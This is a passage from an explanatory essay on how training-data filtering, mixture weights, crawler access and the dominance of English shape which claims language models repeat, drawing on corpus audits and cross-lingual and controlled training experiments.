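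Removing duplicate text would reduce the newspaper column that sixty websites carried in the earlier example to one copy. It would leave in sixty articles by journalists who each reworded the same press release, so the claims in that release would still be repeated throughout the training text.

Not every developer removes copies this thoroughly. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing them across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, which span about a decade, and found that it barely helped. In a snapshot from 2013, they compared the tenth of the text they had kept with the nine-tenths they had removed as duplicates, and a model learned more from the removed part. The text they kept contained more adverts and lists of keywords. They then chose to remove copies only within each snapshot, so a page that stayed online for years can appear dozens of times in FineWeb. Ettinger and colleagues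 likewise cite evidence that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality. Repetition and quality therefore go together to some extent on the web, but this evidence concerns whole pages that people keep online or copy, and is little help in judging which of two conflicting claims is right.

After removing duplicates, the Olmo 3 team put some repetition back. They scored each page with a filter much like DCLM's, which again had "Explain Like I'm Five" among its examples of good text, and ranked the pages within each topic. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. How often a claim appears in the final corpus therefore depends partly on whether it was written in a style that the filter scores highly.

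### Mixture weights

A developer can also add text from outside the general web and decide how much of the training to use it for. A source's share of the training is called its mixture weight, and it can differ a good deal from the source's share of the available text, as it does in the Olmo 3 figures.

| Source | Share of available tokens | Mixture weight | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
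| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The last column divides the tokens used in training by the tokens available, so 0.8 means that the developers left out about a fifth of the PDF text, if they repeated none of it. Together, PDFs and arXiv papers make up 14.5% of the training text, more than five times the share of academic writing in the web audit. Nearly all of the difference comes from the PDFs. To collect them, the team crawled academic websites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million documents, which they cut to 101 million by removing duplicates, private records and files with little readable English. The crawler followed website owners' instructions and did not bypass paywalls, so papers available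 only for purchase are missing. The crawler started from academic sites, but not every file it found was academic, since the filters had to look for items such as bank statements.

In the same table, PDFs are 10.4% of the available tokens but only 1% of the available documents, because the average PDF has about 9,600 tokens and the average web page about 840. If we count only sentences that state a conclusion, as in the invented seed-oil corpus, the specialists' share is probably closer to 1% than to 10%.

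Older mixes also gave extra weight to selected sources. Li and colleagues tested whether this still helped, using a mix modelled on those of Meta's first Llama model and its open imitation, RedPajama. Their mix was 67% Common Crawl and 33% Wikipedia, books, arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Adding the selected sources raised test scores when the web text was poorly filtered, but lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text was Li and colleagues' own filtered version. This gave developers a reason to rely on filtered web pages rather than collect papers. However, the tests mostly cover common sense and general knowledge, where research papers have little to add.

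Recent training mixes differ in how much of their text comes from the web. Marin, an open model from Stanford, takes 92.6% of its text from the web, according to the comparison in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model trained on roughly 80% web text, most of it from the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu collections. Its developers did not remove the overlap between the two, so a page that passes both filters can appear twice.

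Others use more specialised text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the training text as 35.0% English web pages, 5.0% pages in other languages, 35.5% code and 23.9% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Training went through the last category about twice on average and the English web pages about one and a half times. The category's label describes only the subject, however, so it would fit a school algebra exercise as well as a physics paper.

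The share of academic text in the first training stage of the Korean A.X models rose about 25-fold within months. In January, the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) listed academic literature as 0.66% of the first stage, 7.23% of the second and 3.87% of the third. In August, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) listed academic papers as 16.69% of the first stage and web text as 69.91%. The share of academic papers then fell in later stages, as the developers added more specialised training material.

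### How developers choose the weights

These weights can make expertise count for more than volume to some extent, depending on how developers set them. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used for Olmo 3. The team trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, and measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on a set of tests. They fitted a formula to predict the test results from the mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average, limiting how often any text could repeat. In an experiment with a larger model, this kind of mix improved results by about 12% over using each source in proportion to its size.

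So the developers do compare sources with the truth, which the training loss doesn't measure, but only through the answer keys of 52 tests in mathematics, programming, and general and common-sense knowledge. Wettig and colleagues show that the best mix of sources depends heavily on the test. When they looked for the best mix for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics, the share of academic writing rose from 2.7% to 16.8%, close to the maximum they allowed. For HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it fell to 1.9%, and tutorials and recipes made up 20.2%.

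Olmo 3's training data repeats code and mathematics the most, though developers can already check a model's answers in those subjects. On diet, history or economic policy, few test questions have an agreed answer, so the weighting method offers little reason to give experts more weight. It also sets one weight for all papers on a topic, so raising that weight would favor a careful meta-analysis and an article that recommends beef tallow equally.

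Olmo 3's second training stage is short, at 100 billion tokens, and is meant to sharpen particular skills. Academic PDFs make up 5.0% of it. Another 5.9% comes from Reddit threads on academic subjects, which the developers rewrote as multiple-choice questions using the model GPT-4o mini. The claims still come from forum users, but they now look like exam material and lack the cues a model could have used to tell who wrote them.

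### Which writers let the crawlers in

All of these mixes depend on what crawlers can collect. A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which sets out which pages crawlers may copy. Compliance is voluntary, though studies have found that the major AI companies' crawlers generally follow the file.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the use of robots.txt files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and bias. Among the sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites fewer than one. The difference is recent, since only 23% of the reputable sites barred an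 AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its own crawler.

Of 3,179 reputable sites with a robots.txt file, 1,908 barred at least one AI crawler, as did 45 of 493 misinformation sites. If a developer avoided every such site, the ratio of reputable sites to misinformation sites would fall from about six to one to less than three to one. This is the extreme case, since most sites bar some crawlers and not others. But between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites bar CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, so the open corpora will lose reputable text too.

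The study is limited as evidence about experts because it covers news sites, not journals. The reputable sites are also more popular, so they may have more staff to manage such files. A ban doesn't remove the copies Common Crawl made before 2023, and other websites quote and reprint the news. Recent articles, including corrections of older mistakes, are therefore the most likely to be missing from training text.

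Developers can also get good text by licensing articles from publishers that block their crawlers, and some have used books without permission. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he found training on copyrighted works to be fair use, but not building a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that in the same week as Alsup's ruling, another judge found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books to train Llama fair, on a record with no evidence of harm to the market for those books.

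These cases establish that leading developers have used books that are not freely available on the web, so a closed model may have been trained on more of the specialist literature than an open crawler could collect. The cases don't show how much of the training used those books, or how many were monographs and textbooks rather than novels.

### Open corpora, closed models and the step to influence

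The best-known chatbots run on models whose corpora are secret. Penedo and colleagues describe how training text is prepared as a closely guarded trade secret, and Li and colleagues note that even companies that publish their models describe the data only coarsely. We can still learn something about closed corpora from open ones. Developers all crawl the same web, so the raw text of a secret corpus probably also has several times as much blogging as scholarship. They share some methods too. Llama 3's developers, for example, also used a classifier to look for educational text. Wettig and colleagues cite a technique for inferring the mix of a private corpus from the way its model splits words into tokens.

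One project's mixture weights went from under 1% academic text to almost 17% between two models in the same year, so nobody can guess the figure for Claude or Gemini from the figure for Olmo 3. Closed models may also learn from licensed articles, customers' conversations and text that other models wrote, none of which an audit of Common Crawl would measure. The corpora described here are largely English and can't stand in for those in other languages.

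Even a complete list of a model's training sources would not be enough to determine whose claims it repeats. In the invented health question, suppose a developer uses a training mix like Olmo 3's, and 5% of the filtered web pages are academic, as they are after the DCLM filter. Specialists would then have written about 18% of the training text, counting the PDFs and arXiv papers. If popular and forum writers share the rest in their old proportions, and everyone repeats the error as often as before, a model with the lowest possible loss gives the error a probability of 0.63, down from 0.715. The error is still the most likely answer, even with nearly four times as much specialist text.

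The calculation also overstates the specialists' influence, because it assumes that the wording of a question gives no clue to who wrote the text. If a casual wording such as "are seed oils bad for you" is ten times rarer in specialist documents than in the others, the specialists' weight for this prompt drops from 18% to about 2%, and the error rises back to 0.73. Most of the added papers would improve the model's answers to questions phrased like a paper. Real models may do better if they apply what they learn from papers to casual questions, and they may learn more per token from some kinds of text than from others, but a token count cannot measure either effect.

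## What the dominance of English changes

The training text described so far is mostly English. The language of a question is also a very strong source cue, because few people other than Turkish speakers write in Turkish. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore answer in Turkish as Turkish writers do, and the amount of English in its corpus would hardly matter. But real models are trained on limited text in most languages and carry some of what they learn from one language into another, so English writers can influence answers in languages they don't know.

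### How much of the text is English

Common Crawl uses a program to detect the main language of each web page it collects. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English has 42.1% of the pages but only 18.5% of the world's speakers. Chinese has 5.6% of the pages and 14.3% of the speakers, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that 25.0% of pages in August 2026 were bilingual, 35.9% were only in English, and 37.3% were only in other languages. They also estimate that a language model wrote or edited some of the text on about 24% of all pages. The figure is higher for English pages, so some of the English in future corpora will come from earlier models.

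Estimates for the web as a whole vary more. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at 20% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19%. The gap probably depends on how each counts multilingual sites. Training depends more on what crawlers collect than on what exists, and Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented in its archive. In December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to help correct this.

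Developers can change the crawl's language proportions. The Beam model used seven times as much English web text as web text in all other languages combined. Researchers who study multilingual training often choose a more even mix. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tried English shares from 20% to 60%. *TokEval* (2026) and *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) both used a mix of 36.9% English web text, 33.4% text in 30 other languages, and the rest mathematics and code. Even in that mix, Russian made up 18% of the text and Tamil 0.1%.

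The English text in that mix comes from FineWeb-Edu, whose filter more than triples the share of academic writing, while the text in other languages comes from FineWeb2, a general web collection. If all the languages started with the same balance of blogs and papers, the English text would end up with considerably more specialist writing.

### Reading the language mix from a tokenizer

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish such figures. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate some of them from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, which in English are single letters, counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. The result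 is an ordered list of merges, which even secretive companies often release so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

The order of the merges depends on the mix of languages in the sample. Take an invented sample that contains only English and Spanish, with English making up a share α. In every 1,000 characters, "th" occurs 30 times in English and never in Spanish, while "ue" occurs twice in English and 18 times in Spanish. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ue", then "th" was at least as common in the sample:

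30α ≥ 2α + 18(1 − α)

So α is at least 0.39. Suppose the tokenizer also merged "os", which occurs 3 times in English and 12 in Spanish, before "sh", which occurs 9 times in English and never in Spanish. Then 3α + 12(1 − α) ≥ 9α, so α is at most 0.67. Each further comparison can narrow the range.

Hayase and colleagues collected inequalities like these for 112 languages, along with code and several kinds of English text. They had only samples of each language, not the developers' own text, so they looked for the shares that violated the inequalities least. They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes of languages, and the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points per language. The error rose to almost 2 points when they counted pairs in Wikipedia articles for a tokenizer trained on ordinary web pages.

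Researchers have estimated that English made up 99% of the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer. By the same estimates, other languages made up 3% of the text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, 4% for the first two generations of Claude, 39% for GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral Nemo. These models are now outdated, but the figures suggest that developers were paying more attention to other languages by 2024.

But a developer can train the tokenizer and the model on different text. For Llama 3, Meta added about 28,000 merges to GPT-3.5's list, and Hayase and colleagues infer that 48% of the text used to learn those merges was in languages other than English. Meta said only that more than 5% of the model's own training text was non-English. A company may want a tokenizer that handles many languages efficiently even if the model's training text includes little of them, so the 39% for GPT-4o's tokenizer may be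 well above the non-English share of the model's training text.

### What English brings with it

English text reflects the popular opinions of English-speaking countries. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' answers to international opinion surveys leaned towards US and European positions. If a rumour about seed oils spreads mainly through American blogs, a model trained on little Turkish text about the subject may repeat the rumour in Turkish.

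But English is also the language of most international specialist literature, because researchers publish in it to reach colleagues abroad. A model that draws on English text may therefore come closer to the view of Turkish cardiologists than Turkish websites do, depending on which English text it draws on. Suppose Turkish writers repeat a popular error half the time, and the model gives Turkish and English text equal weight. In the earlier worked example, the error had a probability of 0.715 after a plain English prompt and 0.36 after a technical one. Averaging with the plain-prompt figure would raise the probability of the error in Turkish from 0.5 to 0.61, while averaging with the technical-prompt figure would lower it to 0.43.

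Some expertise hardly appears in English. Lawyers who comment on their national codes, and ecologists and historians who describe their regions, mostly write in the language of their readers. The more a model relies on English, the less weight this writing gets. Filters like the one for Olmo 3's academic PDFs exclude some of it entirely, because they remove files with little readable English.

Doctors share an international body of medical trials, but national committees turn it into different advice. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* found that recommendations vary among the G7 countries despite the shared evidence, probably because their populations, health systems and cultures differ. The American Cancer Society recommends that screening for bowel cancer start at 45, while European Commission guidance covers ages 50 to 69, according to *Toward Precision Colorectal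 Cancer Screening*. A 46-year-old in Germany who gets the American answer has received expert advice that European health services don't follow.

Specialists disagree about whether a model should adapt to such differences. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the user's culture, while doctors and language-technology researchers were split. This disagreement affects how models should be scored, because most multilingual medical tests translate a question and keep the original country's answer as the correct one.

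### The same health question in several languages

Models often give different health advice in different languages. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models 426 questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into parts and compare each part with its English counterpart. The summaries differed from the English ones in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language, and the passages on guidelines and evidence differed in 38% to 78%. These figures overstate how often the answers conflicted, because they include partial agreement and missing passages. The researchers didn't test which answers were correct, but noticed that the English ones more often named specific studies and research organisations.

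Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, compared models' answers with expert judgment. They took 1,975 claims about food and health that UK or EU regulators had authorised, translated them, and asked seven models in 21 languages whether the evidence supported each one. The models accepted about 97% of the claims in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Every claim was true by the regulators' standard, so a model that accepted anything would have scored 100%, and the lower scores could partly reflect caution rather than ignorance.

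Two smaller studies compared chatbots with treatment guidelines or a similar reference. *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry* gave three chatbots 20 cases in English and Georgian. Their advice fully matched the reference in 57 of 60 English answers and 46 of 60 Georgian ones. They were always right about whether to prescribe an antibiotic. In the cases that needed one, they chose an accepted drug in all 30 English answers but only 21 of 30 Georgian ones.

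Arabic did better in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, which asked three chatbots 46 questions about managing diabetes while fasting. The answers fully agreed with international guidelines 77% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. Harmful or contradictory advice was more common in Arabic (14%, compared with 8% in English), though the difference in safety scores could be due to chance. The better result could be because there is much more text in Arabic than in Georgian, or because Arabic speakers have more reason than most to write about fasting with diabetes.

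The models' preference for American guidelines can persist when the language changes. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* gave three models 30 cases in which US and non-US guidelines differed, without saying which country's guidelines to use. Each model chose the US recommendation in 27 cases in English and in 24 to 26 cases in French. French is one of the better-represented languages online, so a general shortage of French text probably doesn't explain this. American radiology may dominate what specialists write for each other.

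Language made more difference in *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, which asked ChatGPT-4.5 about bowel cancer screening in particular countries. When asked in English, the model gave answers that fitted Italian practice best and Romanian practice worst. That gap disappeared when the researchers asked in Italian and Romanian. Perhaps the Romanian questions brought out local guidance that the English ones did not.

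### Who invented the radio

Russia celebrates the physicist Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio with an annual Radio Day, while accounts elsewhere usually credit the Italian Guglielmo Marconi. Historians of technology have described the Soviet state's campaign for Popov, and sociologists have long known that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. The most careful answer would therefore mention both men and explain the dispute.

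Guey and colleagues asked eleven models, in twelve languages, about this and 20 other inventions and discoveries, and collected 75,896 answers in June 2026. Some questions were open and others named two candidates. They also used two of the eleven models to record which people each answer mentioned, but didn't rely on either model's records of its own answers.

| Person | Invention | Own language | Named in that language | Named in the others |
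|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

Marconi appeared in nearly every answer about radio, whatever the language, so most Russian answers must have named both him and Popov. Russian speakers therefore usually got the local account alongside the international one. About half of the answers in other languages left Popov out, but they rarely presented Marconi's priority as settled, since fewer than 1% of all answers about radio gave a single name with no sign of a dispute. Insulin had the highest rate of such answers, at 24%. The dispute there is between the Canadian Frederick Banting and the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

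The researchers then tested whether models name people more often in their own language because it contains more text about them, using the length of each person's Wikipedia article in each language as a measure. Asking in a person's own language multiplied the odds of naming him by 1.59, and by 1.50 after controlling for article length, so length explained little of the advantage. The theory of the training loss doesn't predict a large effect of length, because under that theory the answer depends on how often Russian writers name Popov when they discuss who invented radio. A short article can name him as reliably as a long one. Guey and colleagues didn't measure that rate, and they note that an encyclopedia article is a crude stand-in for news, school pages and forums.

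### Whether knowledge crosses between languages

A model may know something and still not bring it up in every language. Kim and Lee (2025) tested this in *Nunchi-Bench* with Korean superstitions, such as the belief that eating seaweed soup on exam day leads to failure. In one set of questions, a user asks whether it is all right to do something that breaks a superstition, like cooking the soup for a roommate before an exam. The model earned up to two points for mentioning the right superstition and lost one for describing it wrongly. The researchers asked in English and Korean, with and without saying that the people involved were Korean.

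| | English | English, Koreans mentioned | Korean | Korean, Koreans mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 92 | 48 | 63 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0 | 20 | 48 | 56 |

Gemini, Google's model, could use its knowledge of Korean superstitions when asked in English, and did so best when the question mentioned Koreans. Asking in Korean was a weaker cue. HyperCLOVA X, a model trained mainly for Korean, did much better in Korean whether or not the question mentioned Koreans. These are older models, and Kim and Lee didn't control which language each fact came from in training. The contrast still suggests that a model can use what it learned in one language to answer in another, but doesn't always, and that a user can sometimes get the local view by naming the place instead of switching languages.

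How consistent a model's answers are across languages also depends on the subject. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four models for the same facts repeatedly in several languages and measured how far the sets of answers diverged. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average divergence was 0.13 for capital cities and about 0.40 for people's occupations and cities of origin. Many people have more than one occupation, so some of the divergence on occupations may not come from errors.

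Some recent models give very consistent answers across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put 48 contested Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with few speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, Claude on 94% and Mistral on only 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

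A model can be consistent across languages and still be wrong in all of them. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore starts with the claims that a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it still gets right in another language. This avoids rewarding shared mistakes, but it misses claims that the model judges correctly only in the other language.

### Why answers get worse in smaller languages

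The simplest explanation is that the model was trained on less text in those languages. This fits the Georgian dental answers but not the Chinese results in Garg and Fetzer's test. Chinese ranked near the bottom with Persian and Hindi, even though Common Crawl has more pages in Chinese than in French or Spanish. Accuracy fell as a language's grammar differed more from English, which suggests that models transfer knowledge more easily between similar languages.

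Training text in other languages may also be of lower quality. Schlicht and colleagues cite studies in which health websites in other languages were often worse than English ones, and a filter that selects educational pages only in English would widen the gap. None of these tests varied the quality of the text while keeping its amount fixed, so they can't separate the effects of quality and amount.

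Weaker language skill has more direct support. Korean writers surely know Korean superstitions better than English writers do, yet most of the models in Kim and Lee's test described them wrongly more often when asked in Korean. A model that has the information but handles Korean badly would make these errors, whereas the writers' beliefs can't easily explain them. Skill could also account for the Georgian answers, where the chatbots were right about when to prescribe but worse at naming the drug, though local prescribing habits might have played a part.

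On other questions, writers in different languages disagree. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) examined the English and Spanish documents behind a chatbot for new mothers and found that the two sets often conflicted, although both came from credible sources. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, when prompted in English rather than Chinese, models judged the same symptoms of depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist, which matches a difference earlier research had found between people. A model with perfect Chinese could still answer differently in Chinese than in English if it was following what Chinese writers say.

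For questions with one right answer, such as which antibiotic suits an infection, gaps between languages are more likely to come from a lack of text and weak language skill, and better models should reduce them. Differences of belief may last longer. In models from 2026, the language of the question still affected who got credit for an invention. A model can also become more consistent across languages by giving everyone the English-language answer. The three models that preferred American guidelines in both English and French were fairly consistent, but their answers would not have helped a French doctor who needed the local recommendation.

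## Training experiments that vary how often a claim appears

The comparisons between languages couldn't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its quality, and the same problem arises within a single language. Claims that appear often on the web are usually true. They also tend to be better written, because editors and teachers have worked on them for longer, and more people have put them into their own words. A model could repeat a common claim because of its frequency or any of these other traits. Researchers can isolate the effect of frequency by writing the training text themselves and changing only how often each claim appears.

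### Rare facts

Without such control, researchers can show that models know common facts better than rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from a few years ago that established this. In one, models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subject. In another, models were reliable only on popular subjects unless they could look things up.

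Smith and colleagues then measured how much a larger model makes up for rarity. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad subjects with millions of papers to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked every reference against databases. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two factors together explained 60% of the variation in quality. On a straight-line fit, ten times as many papers on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in Meta's Llama models. The number of papers is an imperfect measure of frequency, since a larger field also has more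 facts to learn.

Newer models have usually stored rare facts too, but often fail to produce them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the rest. They then asked ordinary questions about the same fact, without the article. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could answer questions about 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. When the model reasoned before answering, these figures rose by 11 points for popular facts and 20 points for rare ones.

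A model may have learned a specialist's finding from a paper and still not give it in reply to a casual question. Many chatbots discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this can remove a correct but rare answer. The paper also notes that a model that has only weakly learned a rare fact tends to give a more common, wrong answer instead.

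Most of these facts were rare but not disputed. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a right answer competed with a rival. The researchers further trained existing models on texts that mentioned the two answers in different proportions, starting from the same model each time. In all nine runs, an answer did better against its rival when the texts mentioned it more often. The size of the effect varied by model and was about ten times as large for Ministral as for Llama.

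### The same problem solved right and wrong

If a true claim and a false one are equally common, a model can't use frequency to choose between them. Konstantin Krestnikov set up this case in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, in the same format and style, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an error.

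In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. The correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might contain a slip that gives 2x + 11, and a wrong solution to the next problem would contain a different slip. In another version, the errors were coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

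Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This makes a model look better than it is when errors are scattered. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, about the average in this corpus. A model that copies frequencies, but can't predict which slip will occur, gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-writing program could have produced:

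share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong answers)

On this measure, a model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are.

| Parameters | Scattered errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
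| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were scattered, the largest of these models gave correct answers nine percentage points more often than they appeared in the training text. The advantage looks far bigger in the usual comparison, where the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one in 87% of pairs. With a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the share of correct answers was almost the same, at 59.4%.

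The smaller models put a good deal of probability on answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained the smallest one on a similar corpus with no errors, it gave correct answers only 64% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

The models did not favor the true rule over the false one at any model size. The scores are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and the models give shorter texts higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, they favored the two rules almost equally. Krestnikov found one exception, a rule that added a constant to the first product in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. With that rule, the correct answers scored 55.6% in the largest model, and he has no explanation for this result.

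The result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made a second version with every name consistently replaced, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of both versions assigned the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### When errors outnumber correct answers

A model can favor the correct answer even when random errors outnumber it in the training text. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models with two or four random errors for each correct solution. Models that copied these frequencies would give correct answers a share of 33.3% and 20%, but the trained models gave them 44.9% and 36.1%. With four errors per correct solution, the other 64% was spread over at least four wrong answers, an average of 16% or less each. The correct answer would therefore often be the model's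 first choice, as in the majority votes described earlier.

The advantage over frequency seems to grow with the number of errors per correct solution, from 6 points with one error to 16 with four. Among solutions of equal length, it grew less, from 7 points to 11. Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage doesn't shrink.

Models favored a coherent false rule as soon as most of the training solutions followed it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% of the solutions followed it, this rose to 90% of pairs. The smallest model still copied frequencies imperfectly, since these figures count how often the false answer was more probable, regardless of the margin, and a perfect copier would score close to 100% in both cases.

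### Why the compression explanation failed

Krestnikov first used compression to explain the difference between the two kinds of error. Anyone who can predict a text well can store it in less space, so training a model to predict is closely related to training it to compress. Correct solutions follow a few short rules. A model has to memorise scattered errors one by one, but it can store a coherent false rule as briefly as a true one. This would explain both results, and it implies that a model should favour the truth more strongly when the false rule is more complicated.

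Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, the program picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. The correct solution won 47% of paired comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two. In the second, a single false rule added a number from a list to the first product in a problem, and Krestnikov lengthened the list from one entry to 64. In the largest model, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 56% to 72%.

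Both effects disappeared when Krestnikov counted all the possible wrong answers. The correct answer's share stayed at 48% when one rule became two, and it fell from 56% to 51% as the list grew. The models had spread the probability of a false answer over more alternatives, so the correct answer could more easily outscore each one without becoming more probable itself. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models filter complicated falsehoods more strongly, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a cause he has measured.

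A later test, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, varied how predictable the errors were. The wrong answer was always the correct product plus an offset. In some corpora, the program chose the offset at random. In others, it chose one of ten offsets based on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. Krestnikov then tested the models on new problems.

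| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share held by correct answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers (two smallest models only) | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.3% to 50.7% |

The models gave correct answers less probability when the errors followed a pattern they could learn. But they still favored the correct answer over the wrong answer that fit the pattern, giving it 64% to 72% of the two answers' combined probability. The rest of the probability on wrong answers went to ones that didn't fit the pattern, so the models may have become less certain of the arithmetic rather than more inclined to follow the pattern. Krestnikov deleted the models and kept only ratios of probabilities, which can't show which happened. The corpora with random errors and those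 with learnable errors also contained different problems, so one set may have been slightly harder.

### From false arithmetic to popular misconceptions

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial chatbots or experts, so applying his results to them is an inference. Some mistakes on the web resemble his scattered errors. People who misremember the year of a battle give different years, and a model can learn the right one from a modest number of careful writers. Popular misconceptions are more like his false rule. Writers who think that seed oils cause inflammation mostly say so in similar, predictable terms. If the comparison holds, a model won't filter out a misconception just because it is false.

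Arithmetic differs from nutrition in a way that could weaken this inference. A single rule for multiplying out brackets solves thousands of problems, so each correct solution helps the model predict the others. There is no comparable rule for working out whether linoleic acid raises inflammation. If a corpus contains one correct and one incorrect statement about such a question, in the same style and with nothing else on the subject, the model has no basis for favouring the correct one. Even the nine-point advantage over scattered errors might disappear for isolated facts.

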